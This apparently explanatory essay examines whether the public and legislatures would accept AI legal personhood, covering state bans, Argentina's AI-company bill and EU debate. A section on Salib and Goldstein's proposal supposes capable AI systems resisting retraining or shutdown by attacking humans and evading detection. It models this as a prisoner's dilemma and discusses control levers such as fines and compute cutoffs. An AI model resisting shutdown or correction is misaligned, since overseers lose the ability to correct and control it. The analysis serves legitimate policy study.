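# Would society accept legal personhood for AI? The conditions for public and legislative consent

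## What legal personhood is and how a society could grant it

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Humans have it from birth and companies from registration. No country has extended it to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, but in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for companies run by AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that no country should make AI agents legal persons. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) followed the exchange, in which both men treated personhood as something a state grants or withholds as a whole. In law, personhood consists of separate rights and duties, and the public might accept some for AI and reject others.

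### A bundle of rights and duties

Most lawyers have treated legal personhood as a yes-or-no matter. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) calls this the Orthodox View. Under it, anything that holds legal rights or duties, or can hold them, is a person, and everything else is a thing. Kurki thinks this view fits the facts badly. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War could appeal criminal convictions, and animal welfare laws plausibly give animals some rights, yet hardly anybody classes either group as legal persons under those laws.

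Kurki instead proposes a bundle theory, in which personhood consists of many separable rights and duties. An entity with most of them is a person, but the border is fuzzy. The passive ones, which require no action from the holder, are protection of life, liberty and body, the ability to own property, freedom from being someone's property, and standing in court (the right to bring a case, through a representative if necessary). The active ones, which require some understanding of what one is doing, include making contracts without a representative and answering for crimes and damage.

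Legal persons can have very different bundles of rights and duties. Examples are a company, a newborn child and an imaginary AI system that a legislature has allowed to own property but not to vote.

| | Company | Newborn child | Hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns property | Yes | Yes, under a guardian's management | Yes |
| Makes contracts | Yes, through its officers | No, a guardian acts | Yes, perhaps subject to a human veto |
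| Answers for damage | Yes | No | Yes, from its own assets |
| Has a protected right to life | No | Yes | No |
| Can have an owner | Yes, its shareholders | No | The statute would have to settle this |
| Votes in national elections | No | No | No |

Companies' legal rights can differ from country to country. American courts give companies some constitutional rights, including free speech, but Kurki notes that business companies typically do not hold such rights under European human rights doctrine.

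A child's legal powers grow with age. Kurki gives the example of Finland's law on religious membership, under which parents decide for a child under 12. From 12, nobody can change the child's affiliation without the child's written consent, and from 15 the child can start the change but needs the parents' consent. An adult decides alone. Kurki applies the same kind of scale to AI, so that a system might make contracts that somebody else can cancel, or hold assets under an arrangement that a human can revoke. An AI could therefore have legal status while still being, in effect, a ward.

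*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, centres on this flexibility. It proposes choosing whichever obligations solve a given problem. One of its combinations is "sanctionability without suffrage", under which a court could punish an AI but the AI could not vote. One reason to withhold the vote is that software copies easily. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that a single company could manufacture voters in very large numbers. A legislature could make an AI liable for damage without creating that problem.

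### Natural persons, juristic persons and sentience

A natural person is a human being, who holds fundamental rights because they are human. A juristic person is a non-human entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a person for limited purposes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes the law as creating juristic persons but merely recognising natural ones. Companies of a given type cease to exist if a legislature abolishes that type, whereas human beings whom the law stops recognising still exist and have the same claim to recognition as before.

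Kurki is more sceptical of that contrast, since states have stripped human beings of personhood by decree. Slavery is the clearest example. Under the old common-law doctrine of coverture, a wife's legal identity largely disappeared into her husband's. Modern human rights law forbids states from removing personhood in these ways, but that protection is itself a product of law. Leibo and colleagues go further and call the whole distinction a leftover from the search for essences.

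The distinction between natural personhood and the kind companies have still matters for consent. Some writers propose natural personhood for certain future AI systems, and a voter who would tolerate a new type of company might object to a new kind of rights-holder. The two grants also differ in how easily a later parliament could revoke them.

Arguments about legal personhood often bring in sentience and moral status, both of which differ from it. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake, whatever the law says. Enslaved people had both but lacked most of what legal personhood confers. Companies are registered as legal persons without any check on whether they can feel.

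The company alone shows that a legal person need not be sentient. Leibo and colleagues offer two more examples, though both are weaker than they look. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Alexander and colleagues reply that an action against a ship is a way to reach its owner, and that the legal person in the second example is really an organisation of humans with duties towards the river.

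There is probably still some limit on what the law can make a person. The philosophers David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, hold that an AI becomes a legal person as soon as a head of state, a legislature or a court decides that it is one. Kurki objects that a parliament could pass an act making a particular sip of coffee a person, but nobody would know what the act meant. On Kurki's account, rights can do something for an entity only if things can go well or badly for it. That mainly leaves sentient beings and organised groups, with AI as a possible third case.

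In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) say the usual criteria for natural personhood are sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and judge that today's language models do not meet them. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both kinds of personhood for AI, and they also make consciousness a requirement for natural personhood. A campaign for AI as a natural person therefore has to persuade people that AI has the required kind of mind, while a campaign for AI as a juristic person does not.

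### Where AI stands in law now

AI systems have no legal rights or duties. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law and found that every jurisdiction to have ruled on AI's status classes it as an object. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person to hold liable, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. According to AI Frontiers, American law has not yet settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else, but in each case a person or a company is responsible for it.

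Two apparent exceptions come up often. Saudi Arabia supposedly made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but Kurki could find no clear legal effect and considers it a marketing stunt. Virginia's legislature gave delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gunkel takes the wording literally. Kurki notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles, and that a driver who crushed a delivery robot would presumably compensate its owner. The legislature probably wanted a short way to apply the traffic rules to the robots.

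### How the status could arrive, and who would have to agree

The most direct route is a statute, which needs a majority in the legislature and, in many countries, the signature of a president or monarch. The public takes part only through elections. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that if one state gave AI systems some legal personality, other states would probably recognise it. Foreign companies already trade on the basis of such recognition, so people might have to deal with AI persons that their own parliament never voted on.

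In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution that raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause, but the vote did not make this law. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, reports a widespread backlash from technologists and finds no trace of the idea in the Parliament's later resolutions.

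Judges could grant AI legal personhood without any vote. Ehrett, who wants American courts to refuse, thinks lawyers would argue by analogy from cases on the rights of companies and on intelligent animals. In the animal cases, an advocacy group asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as unlawfully detained persons. It lost, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. That reasoning might not exclude AI systems for long, since software that can sign a contract and pay damages is better suited to bearing duties than a chimpanzee. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has already asked in print whether a sentient AI might have a right to free speech.

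This route requires only the judges' consent, at least at first. A legislature can usually overturn a ruling that interprets ordinary law. It can also act beforehand, as four American states have done by passing exclusion laws, which declare that AI cannot be a legal person. But an ordinary statute cannot overturn a ruling that rests on the constitution.

A constitutional amendment requires the broadest agreement among politicians. In the United States, it ordinarily needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. It would also be the most durable way to grant or ban AI personhood, because it binds both judges and later legislatures.

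Only a referendum puts the question to the public directly. Ireland holds one for every constitutional amendment, and about half of the American states let citizens force a vote on some laws. Elsewhere, a government would have to choose to hold one, and if it expected to lose, it could grant personhood another way.

The remaining option is for AI agents to act through a company, which is already a legal person. If they make all its decisions, they can in practice buy, sell, sue and hold money in the company's name without having any legal status themselves. AI Frontiers observes that the American exclusion laws do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation, so somebody might be able to set one up under existing rules. The founders would have to agree, and a registrar would have to accept the paperwork. The legislature would have given its consent when it wrote its company law,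 quite possibly before anyone had thought of AI-run companies.

Argentina shows how much resistance a government can meet when it openly proposes this. Milei had spoken of "non-human corporations", but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported in July 2026 that the bill required a human administrator for the new "automated company" and made the company liable for damage its AI caused. Critics were not satisfied. The bill also covered organisations run wholly or partly by software protocols, and in August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the government's leader in the Senate promised a rewrite under which a human being or a legal person must always take responsibility. El Día concluded that this ruled out a company with no human participation. That may be slightly too strong, because the "legal person" can be another company, and human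 participation then depends on who runs that company. In late September, *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* (Pessarini, 2026) reported that the bill was still in committee and that critics were asking how a court could prove fault when an algorithm had made the decision.

### Opinion, consent and acceptance

People who argue over whether society would "accept" AI personhood may mean any of three things. One is a favourable answer in a survey, which commits the respondent to nothing and requires no prior thought about the subject.

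Consent is agreement to a legal change. A legislature can give it, and so can the public, either in a vote or through opinion that remains stable from year to year and across differently worded polls. A single poll showing 55% in favour would not be consent. It might encourage a legislator to introduce a bill, but legislators would then have to deal with opposition, amendments and details that surveys leave out.

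Acceptance comes after the legal change, as people live with it. It shows in whether people sign contracts with the new legal persons, whether juries award them damages, and whether the next government keeps the law. The robot Sophia's citizenship is an extreme example of a declaration without substance. American companies are a more instructive case. Courts gave them constitutional rights without a popular vote, and those rights have lasted well over a century, though people still argue about them.

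Any of the three can occur without the others. A country's courts could recognize AIs as legal persons while most citizens objected, and the public could get used to it later. A country could also have a sympathetic public for decades without passing a law that grants personhood.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, expects a substantial push for personhood soon, from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves. There are four main views of how societies will respond. The first is that they will refuse, because people want to keep personhood for humans and human organisations and, as Harari warns, want a human to hold accountable when things go wrong. The second, which follows from Milei's side of the argument, is that legislatures will adopt a limited status as a practical tool, because the authorities can fine, disable or dissolve an AI that is inside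 the legal system. The third is that AI systems will gain rights once enough people believe that the systems they talk to can feel. The fourth is that people would accept AI personhood if humans kept the power to decide what AI may do, to override it and to stop it.

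## The view that society will refuse

Tennessee, the most recent of the four American states to exclude AI from legal personhood, passed its law by a combined vote of 119 to 8 across its two chambers. People who expect society to refuse AI personhood start from votes like this. They can add that opponents include both trade unions and evangelical leaders, and that some reasons for refusing would hold however capable AI became.

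### How the bans began and spread

The first exclusion law was mostly about nature and animals. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, then a member of Idaho's House of Representatives, warned a committee about an orangutan with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel with robot sex workers. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reviews the hearings in Idaho and Utah and concludes that the sponsors used apocryphal stories to stir up a moral panic. Liebman chairs an animal-justice programme at a law school and opposes the laws, so this conclusion is not neutral, but the quotations come from the record.

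Nichols's bill became law the same year. (AI Frontiers gives its number as HB 720, Liebman as HB 647.) Under the law, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". ChatGPT did not exist yet, and AI Frontiers describes AI as almost an afterthought in the early bills.

North Dakota followed in 2023 with a weaker law. The bill as introduced would have denied personhood to AI, animals, the environment, corporations and governmental entities. Taken literally, it would have stripped every company in the state of its legal status. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Liebman therefore does not class the law with the Idaho and Utah bans, while AI Frontiers does. Of the four laws usually counted as exclusions, it would be fairer to describe three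 as outright bans or exclusions and one as a definition.

A 2024 Utah law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and a long list of other things. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a Senate committee that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in Utah. Sponsors in other states copied the text. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* found the same 11 prohibited categories, with the same definitions, in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. A Republican introduced the Washington bill three months after voters in one city had given a river legal rights. Its list includes AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather.

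Tennessee's SB 837 is the first of these laws to concern machines alone. Its Republican sponsors, Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, filed it in February 2025. LegiList's *SB 837* summarises the original version, which excluded AI from the terms "person", "life" and "natural person" and also defined "human being". A Senate amendment removed everything except the change to the definition of "person" in the state's code. As worded in the companion bill, Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee House Bill HB0849* (2025), the definition includes companies and excludes "artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware" and machines of any type.

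Tennessee's SB 837 became law in April 2026, though some accounts from later in the year still listed it as pending. The Senate passed it by 26 votes to 6 on 6 April and the House by 93 to 2 two days later, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). The legislative history on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, shows that it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, and the law firm Orrick gives 23 April as the date it took effect.

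### The bills that have not passed

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of what it calls the first comprehensive documentation of the movement, counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills of this kind since 2022. Eight of those states have not passed one into law. The four best-known attempts differ considerably in scope.

| State | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (HB 469) | Declares AI "nonsentient"; bars personhood, marriage, property and company office; sets liability and safety duties | In a House committee on 22 November 2026, with no vote |
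| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Bars personhood for AI | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; not enacted |
| Missouri (AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act) | Declares AI "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Bars AI from marriage and from any other right or duty; declares it not conscious | Not enacted |

AI Frontiers still counted only four enacted laws on 1 September 2026. The regular sessions in Oklahoma, Missouri and Wisconsin had ended months earlier, so those three bills have almost certainly died, and their sponsors would have to start again in 2027. The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows that Ohio's bill is still in committee. The bill will lapse in a few weeks, when the two-year session closes at the end of December.

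HB 469 is the most ambitious of these bills, and the only one that the comedian Stephen Colbert has covered in a monologue. It would make the owner or user of an AI system liable for harm the system caused, unless product-liability law made the developer liable. Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control" and report serious incidents to the authorities. Ehrett broadly supports the bill in a brief for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, but finds it badly drafted. Its definition of AI seems to cover even calculators, and it does not define "proper oversight". Ehrett expected technology firms and other businesses to oppose the bill.

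### Three motives

Some sponsors object on religious grounds. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, cites the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that God made only humans in his own image, and told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be human. A voter who believes this has no reason to change their mind as AI improves. Kalantry (2025) points out in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. The religious belief also explains this combination, which puzzles some lawyers. The combination would be hard to defend if personhood depended on abilities, since a chatbot can do far more than an embryo, but it is consistent if personhood depends on being human.

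This is probably the most durable of the motives, though it may not be the most widespread. Ehrett complains that the idea of God-given natural rights has lost much of its support, partly because of secularisation, and that Americans now tend to think of rights as choices that governments make. If so, fewer voters will refuse for this reason in future, but those who do will be no easier to persuade.

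A second motive is the fear that companies will blame their software. Representative Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Recent lawsuits give some grounds for this fear. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the security expert Schneier (2026) recounts how a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbot for months. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words and that product-liability law did not apply because it was offering a service. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025. OpenAI also invoked free speech when the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide.

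Neither of those defences made the chatbot a person. Character.AI relied on the rights of its listeners, and Ehrett, who sees the case as a step towards AI personhood, concedes that one reading of the case rests on the company's own right to speak. The lawsuits do show that AI firms will try unusual arguments to escape liability, and they could try to shift it to an AI person with no money. But a legislature could grant personhood and still keep the company liable for whatever its AI did. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, so a blanket ban does not make companies any more accountable. Someone who opposes personhood only for this reason might accept it if companies stayed liable.

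The third motive is alarm at what chatbots are doing to people's relationships. Maynard told a local news site that people were trying to marry AI companions, and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* repeated the remarks. The Ohio and Wisconsin bills would both have ruled out such marriages. The Tennessee sponsors' announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026), cited deaths linked to AI companions, as well as robots appointed as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who had tried to run an AI system for office.

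Ehrett's rationale for this motive is that laws teach people what to regard as normal, so making AI a legal person would remove any remaining stigma around having one as a partner. That seems plausible for marriage but much less so for a right to hold a bank account. No jurisdiction currently allows marriage to an AI, and AI Frontiers suggests that worried legislators could ban only such marriages and the recognition of those performed elsewhere. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* doubts that calling ChatGPT a non-person would prevent any child from becoming attached to it. It is also uncertain how such attachments will affect future votes, because people who love a chatbot may end up wanting rights for it.

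### Who has joined the opposition

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 suggests that opposition to AI personhood extends beyond a few conservative legislatures. The declaration sets out principles for keeping AI under human control, and Alexander and Simon report that it calls for a ban on AI personhood. Its endorsers, listed alongside the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; and Megan Garcia, the mother who sued Character.AI. In the poll, 77% of likely US voters said AI must stay under human control.

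The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Many of the others are small firms, such as a travel website, and local groups.

Support for refusal also comes from unexpected sources. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues from the socialist left that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability, and that robot personhood would extend this practice. The head of Microsoft's AI division, quoted in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* in September 2026, called AI agents "internally hollow" and said they must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. On 30 October Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News in *Pope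 offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The reason he reportedly gave was closer to Nader's concerns than to Claggett's.

The opponents of AI personhood agree on very little else and oppose it for different reasons, which makes their opposition hard to overcome. A firm guarantee of company liability might satisfy a consumer group, but it would do nothing for an evangelical who thinks only humans can be persons, or for an actor who expects to lose work to a machine.

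The signatures are weaker evidence than the names make them look, though. Signatories endorsed a whole document, which also covers monopolies, child safety and shutdown mechanisms, and personhood may have mattered little to many of them. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added that some of the liability provisions would need more work. Some of the most detailed arguments against personhood also came from people and organisations linked to the coalition. Anthony Aguirre, co-author of *The Rights Monster*, is president of the Future of Life Institute, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published Ehrett's brief, is the first organisation on the list.

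### The arguments for refusing

Hoel and Aguirre argue against both routes to personhood, starting with natural personhood. They hold that humans have fundamental rights because each of us is a single subject of experience who lasts through time and whose life can go very well or very badly. An AI would need the same kind of consciousness to qualify. They think the architecture of current systems makes any consciousness unlikely, but their argument does not depend on this. They argue that even a conscious language model would not qualify, because leading AI systems increasingly work as swarms of agents, and it is unclear which enduring individual would hold the rights.

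Hoel and Aguirre object to juristic personhood for AI because they expect it to lead to further rights. Rights are largely freedom from other people's control, as Hoel puts it in a summary of the paper, so giving AI rights means giving up control over it. A company cannot plead its own case, whereas an AI can do so tirelessly, and people find it much easier to imagine a mind behind a chatbot than behind a corporation. Hoel and Aguirre therefore expect each right to help AI systems gain the next, until they have nearly every right a human has, which is the "rights monster" of the paper's title.

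They think the slide could begin with company law. American companies have accumulated many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections, and an AI in sole charge of a company could exercise all of them. Delaware, where a large share of American companies register, is exploring a type of single-member company that an AI agent would run entirely. Hoel thinks proposals like this one could start the slide in 2027.

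The history of companies supports part of the slope argument. Ehrett notes that American business corporations had only the powers in their charters at the country's founding, and that courts later gave them free speech and religious freedom. Yet companies have never had a vote in national elections, so a legal person can gain rights for two centuries and still stop well short of the full set. Hoel and Aguirre would answer that companies have never argued for themselves. That is a real difference, but the slope argument is still a forecast, because nobody has yet observed an AI system using one legal right to win another.

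Their recommendations are meant to keep refusal workable. They recommend that natural persons control every AI system and that owners have to register them. A court should be able to read how an AI reached its decisions, so that nobody can use it to avoid responsibility. They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If AI systems might be able to suffer, denying them every protection could become morally uncomfortable, and society would find it easier to keep refusing if everyone knew that the systems were not conscious. But scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, so it is unclear whether engineers could build such systems and convince the public that they had.

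Ehrett worries more about what personhood would do to human beings, and predicts four consequences. Victims would find it harder to win damages, partly because a chatbot is only an interface to a model spread across many data centres, and a court would struggle to say which of the two caused the harm. AI companies would gain political power, because if AI persons could run only on a company's hardware, the company would become their guardian and could appeal to the public on behalf of its "helpless" wards. Loneliness would get worse, and family formation would decline further. And if AI earned personhood by performing well on cognitive tests, people with intellectual disabilities would seem to have a weaker claim to it.

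The point about guardianship is the most original of these, and it would apply even to an AI that deserved protection. The point about disability is narrower, because it counts only against granting personhood on the basis of intelligence. A legislature that gave an AI the legal status of a small company would not be judging its mind.

Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, add a reason why research may never compel the public to accept AI personhood. Tests of AI will get better, but people will still have to interpret whether what the tests detect amounts to consciousness, and that interpretation will remain open to dispute. They see the argument over consciousness as a proxy for one over moral and legal protection. If so, a sceptical public could always find grounds to refuse AI rights, though supporters could also keep finding grounds to ask for them.

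### How much the votes prove

Two of the fullest cases for refusing AI personhood come from opponents who do not sound confident that society will refuse it. Hoel and Aguirre call the position under the state bans "unstable" and think it inevitable that pressure for AI rights will keep growing. Ehrett writes that legal rights for AI, at least in some jurisdictions, look like "a matter of time". Campaigners have an incentive to sound the alarm, so these predictions deserve somewhat less weight.

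There is reason to be cautious about the votes for the exclusion laws, because legislators risked little by casting them. AI systems had no rights in Idaho or Tennessee before the laws and have none now, and AI Frontiers expects little immediate effect. Nobody lost money or a legal claim. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found virtually no organised opposition to any of the bills, so a legislator could please some constituents by voting yes and annoy almost nobody.

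The more ambitious bills have done worse. North Dakota's passed only after legislators cut it down to a definition, and Tennessee's passed after the Senate trimmed it. Ohio's, which includes duties for owners and developers, has sat in committee for about a year. This is a small sample, and most bills in most legislatures die for reasons unrelated to their merits. Oklahoma's simple ban also died, after 94 votes in favour. But nothing so far shows that legislators would make sacrifices to keep AI from becoming a legal person.

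The laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative, and even that is not quite settled. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law on the ground that the legislature has intruded on the work of the courts. The Regulatory Review describes the case as pending. Liebman also wants judges to keep deciding such questions, and cites the poor quality of the debates in Idaho and Utah as a reason.

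Critics argue that the bans are premature. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade was 25% to 30%. It objects that none of the laws has a sunset clause, under which the law would expire unless renewed, or a procedure for reviewing the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the evidence had changed. Britain has a similar standing committee that advises Parliament on which animals can feel.

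The complaint about science applies more to the failed and pending bills than to the enacted laws. Legislators in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin proposed to declare that AI is not sentient or conscious, and Ehrett thinks such declarations backfire even by the legislators' own aims. Maynard says AI should have no more rights than a hammer, but Ehrett observes that no legislature has felt the need to clarify that hammers are not persons. The Idaho and Tennessee laws deny AI a legal status and make no claim about its mind. Tennessee's legislators dropped a proposed clause about "life". Since a company can be a legal person without feeling anything, denying personhood to AI does not settle whether it has feelings.

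All four laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by majority vote, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. A legislature could also leave them in place and create a limited status for certain AI systems in a new act, which would prevail where the two conflicted. AI Frontiers is right that such laws can be difficult to undo, but the practical obstacle is political. Before the ban, an AI might have gained a right because a judge found one and no legislator objected. Now a legislator has to ask colleagues to vote for AI personhood, which few politicians would want to do.

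These bans also leave the company route open. If Delaware created companies run entirely by AI, one could presumably own a warehouse in Memphis and sue its tenants. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it fits so badly with such companies. Ohio's bill, the only one that has not advanced, would deal with the problem by barring AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

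The Tennessee House's 93 to 2 vote against AI personhood shows that the idea had no constituency there that members were afraid of offending. Opposition crossed party lines, since Republicans hold only about three-quarters of the 99 seats. Any government that proposed AI personhood there next year would lose badly. The vote is much weaker evidence about a decade from now, or about other places. Only about 4% of Americans live in the four states with exclusion laws, and all four have Republican legislatures. The members also had nothing to weigh against their dislike of the idea. Nobody was offering them a compensation fund for people harmed by AI, or new business for the state, and few of their voters were asking for protection for a companion they believed could feel.

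Delaware could provide a harder test of this view. It earns a large part of its public revenue from companies that register there, and companies run by AI could bring in more. If its legislators considered that revenue and still rejected AI personhood, that would be better evidence of lasting refusal than all four exclusion laws.

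## The view that personhood will come as a practical legal tool

People who hold this view expect lawmakers to create a limited legal status for AI because commerce and the courts need one, whatever anybody believes about AI minds. Tennessee is the latest state to ban AI personhood, but like Wyoming it already lets people register decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members leave decisions to an algorithm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the step from such laws to a company run by AI agents as modest. If so, a legislature could reject AI personhood on principle and still pass something close to it as company law.

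### Why anyone would need it

States have often created legal persons for convenience. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) lists companies, foundations and international organisations as examples. Each gives outsiders a predictable party to deal with and puts liability in one place.

The need for AI personhood would come from people delegating tasks to AI. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one made the decision or on whose behalf. AI Frontiers makes the same point about harm in general, arguing that a victim may struggle to prove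 that any particular person or company was at fault if an agent acted independently.

Victims only have to prove fault where the law requires it, though. Under strict liability, the owner or developer pays even if they were careful. AI Frontiers accepts that existing rules, possibly including strict liability, can deal with today's language models, so the argument from need applies mostly to agents more independent than those people use now.

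AI-run companies might also exist before legislators have voted on them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2016 that American company statutes already let a firm's operating agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, replied in 2018 that this would let algorithms operate through companies that regulators could not effectively reach. If such companies multiplied, a legislature might write a statute mainly to control them, which would be much easier to vote for than AI rights.

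### Giving an AI something to lose

The most developed case for a limited status is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong. They aim to protect people from future AI systems that match human abilities and pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Salib and Goldstein start from the current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system has the wrong goals has strong reason to retrain it or shut it down, and the police and courts will take the developer's side. A capable system then has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve any goal once it is off. Salib and Goldstein describe this conflict with made-up scores. They use "attack" to mean anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown.

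| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000.

Punishment does not solve the problem, because a court cannot deter an AI by threatening to have it shut down if the AI expects to be shut down anyway. Salib and Goldstein also reject the alternative of giving AIs a legal right not to be shut down. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more powerful, and they would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

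A contract is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001 points, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. A court can enforce the sale of a vaccine, but it could not enforce a single peace treaty, because the winner of a war would control the courts. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it.

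Once an AI has money and customers, the law can take them away. A court could fine the AI in proportion to its offence, or bar it from certain kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer loses a licence. AI Frontiers adds that a judge could cut off a law-breaking AI's access to the computing power it needs to run. These penalties can work even if the AI feels no fear, provided its behaviour changes when one course of action would bring greater losses than another.

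Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to keep a log of how it used its computing power. They would set fines according to how far an offence helped the AI to escape control, because the offence would often cause no immediate harm.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, out of their calculation. They say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000 points, and attacking a peaceful partner would earn more. Very frequent trade would help keep the discount small, since little time would pass between exchanges.

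Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other limits to the model. Even with contracts, each side may attack because it expects the other to. The incentives also fail for an AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses, or that had no use for anything humans could sell it. It is also unknown how real systems would respond to fines. Arbel and colleagues have put online a simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change. This is mildly encouraging, but an agent might behave differently if it expected to escape detection.

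Salib and Goldstein think the public would accept contract rights for AI more readily than rights based on AI welfare, which they describe as a sacrifice by humans for the benefit of machines. People have a poor record of making such sacrifices. Many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common. In return for granting contract rights, voters would get vaccines and a lower risk of catastrophe.

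The proposal would still be hard to defend to voters. A legislator would have to tell constituents that some AI systems may have reason to attack them and that the remedy is to let those systems hold bank accounts. Many voters would ask why anyone was building such systems. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on dangerous systems might be wise, but doubt that it is feasible. They also want legislatures to grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous, as a sign of good faith. That would make the politics even harder, because voters would then have the least reason to think the rights were necessary.

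### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament has already considered a practical form of AI personhood. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), which dealt with robots. The legal affairs committee backed her text in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Future Timeline's *EU considers “electronic personhood” for robots* (2017).

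The full Parliament followed on 16 February. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, but a law firm's note, CMS's *Do robots have rights?*, gives it as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. On either count, about two-thirds or more of those taking part voted in favour.

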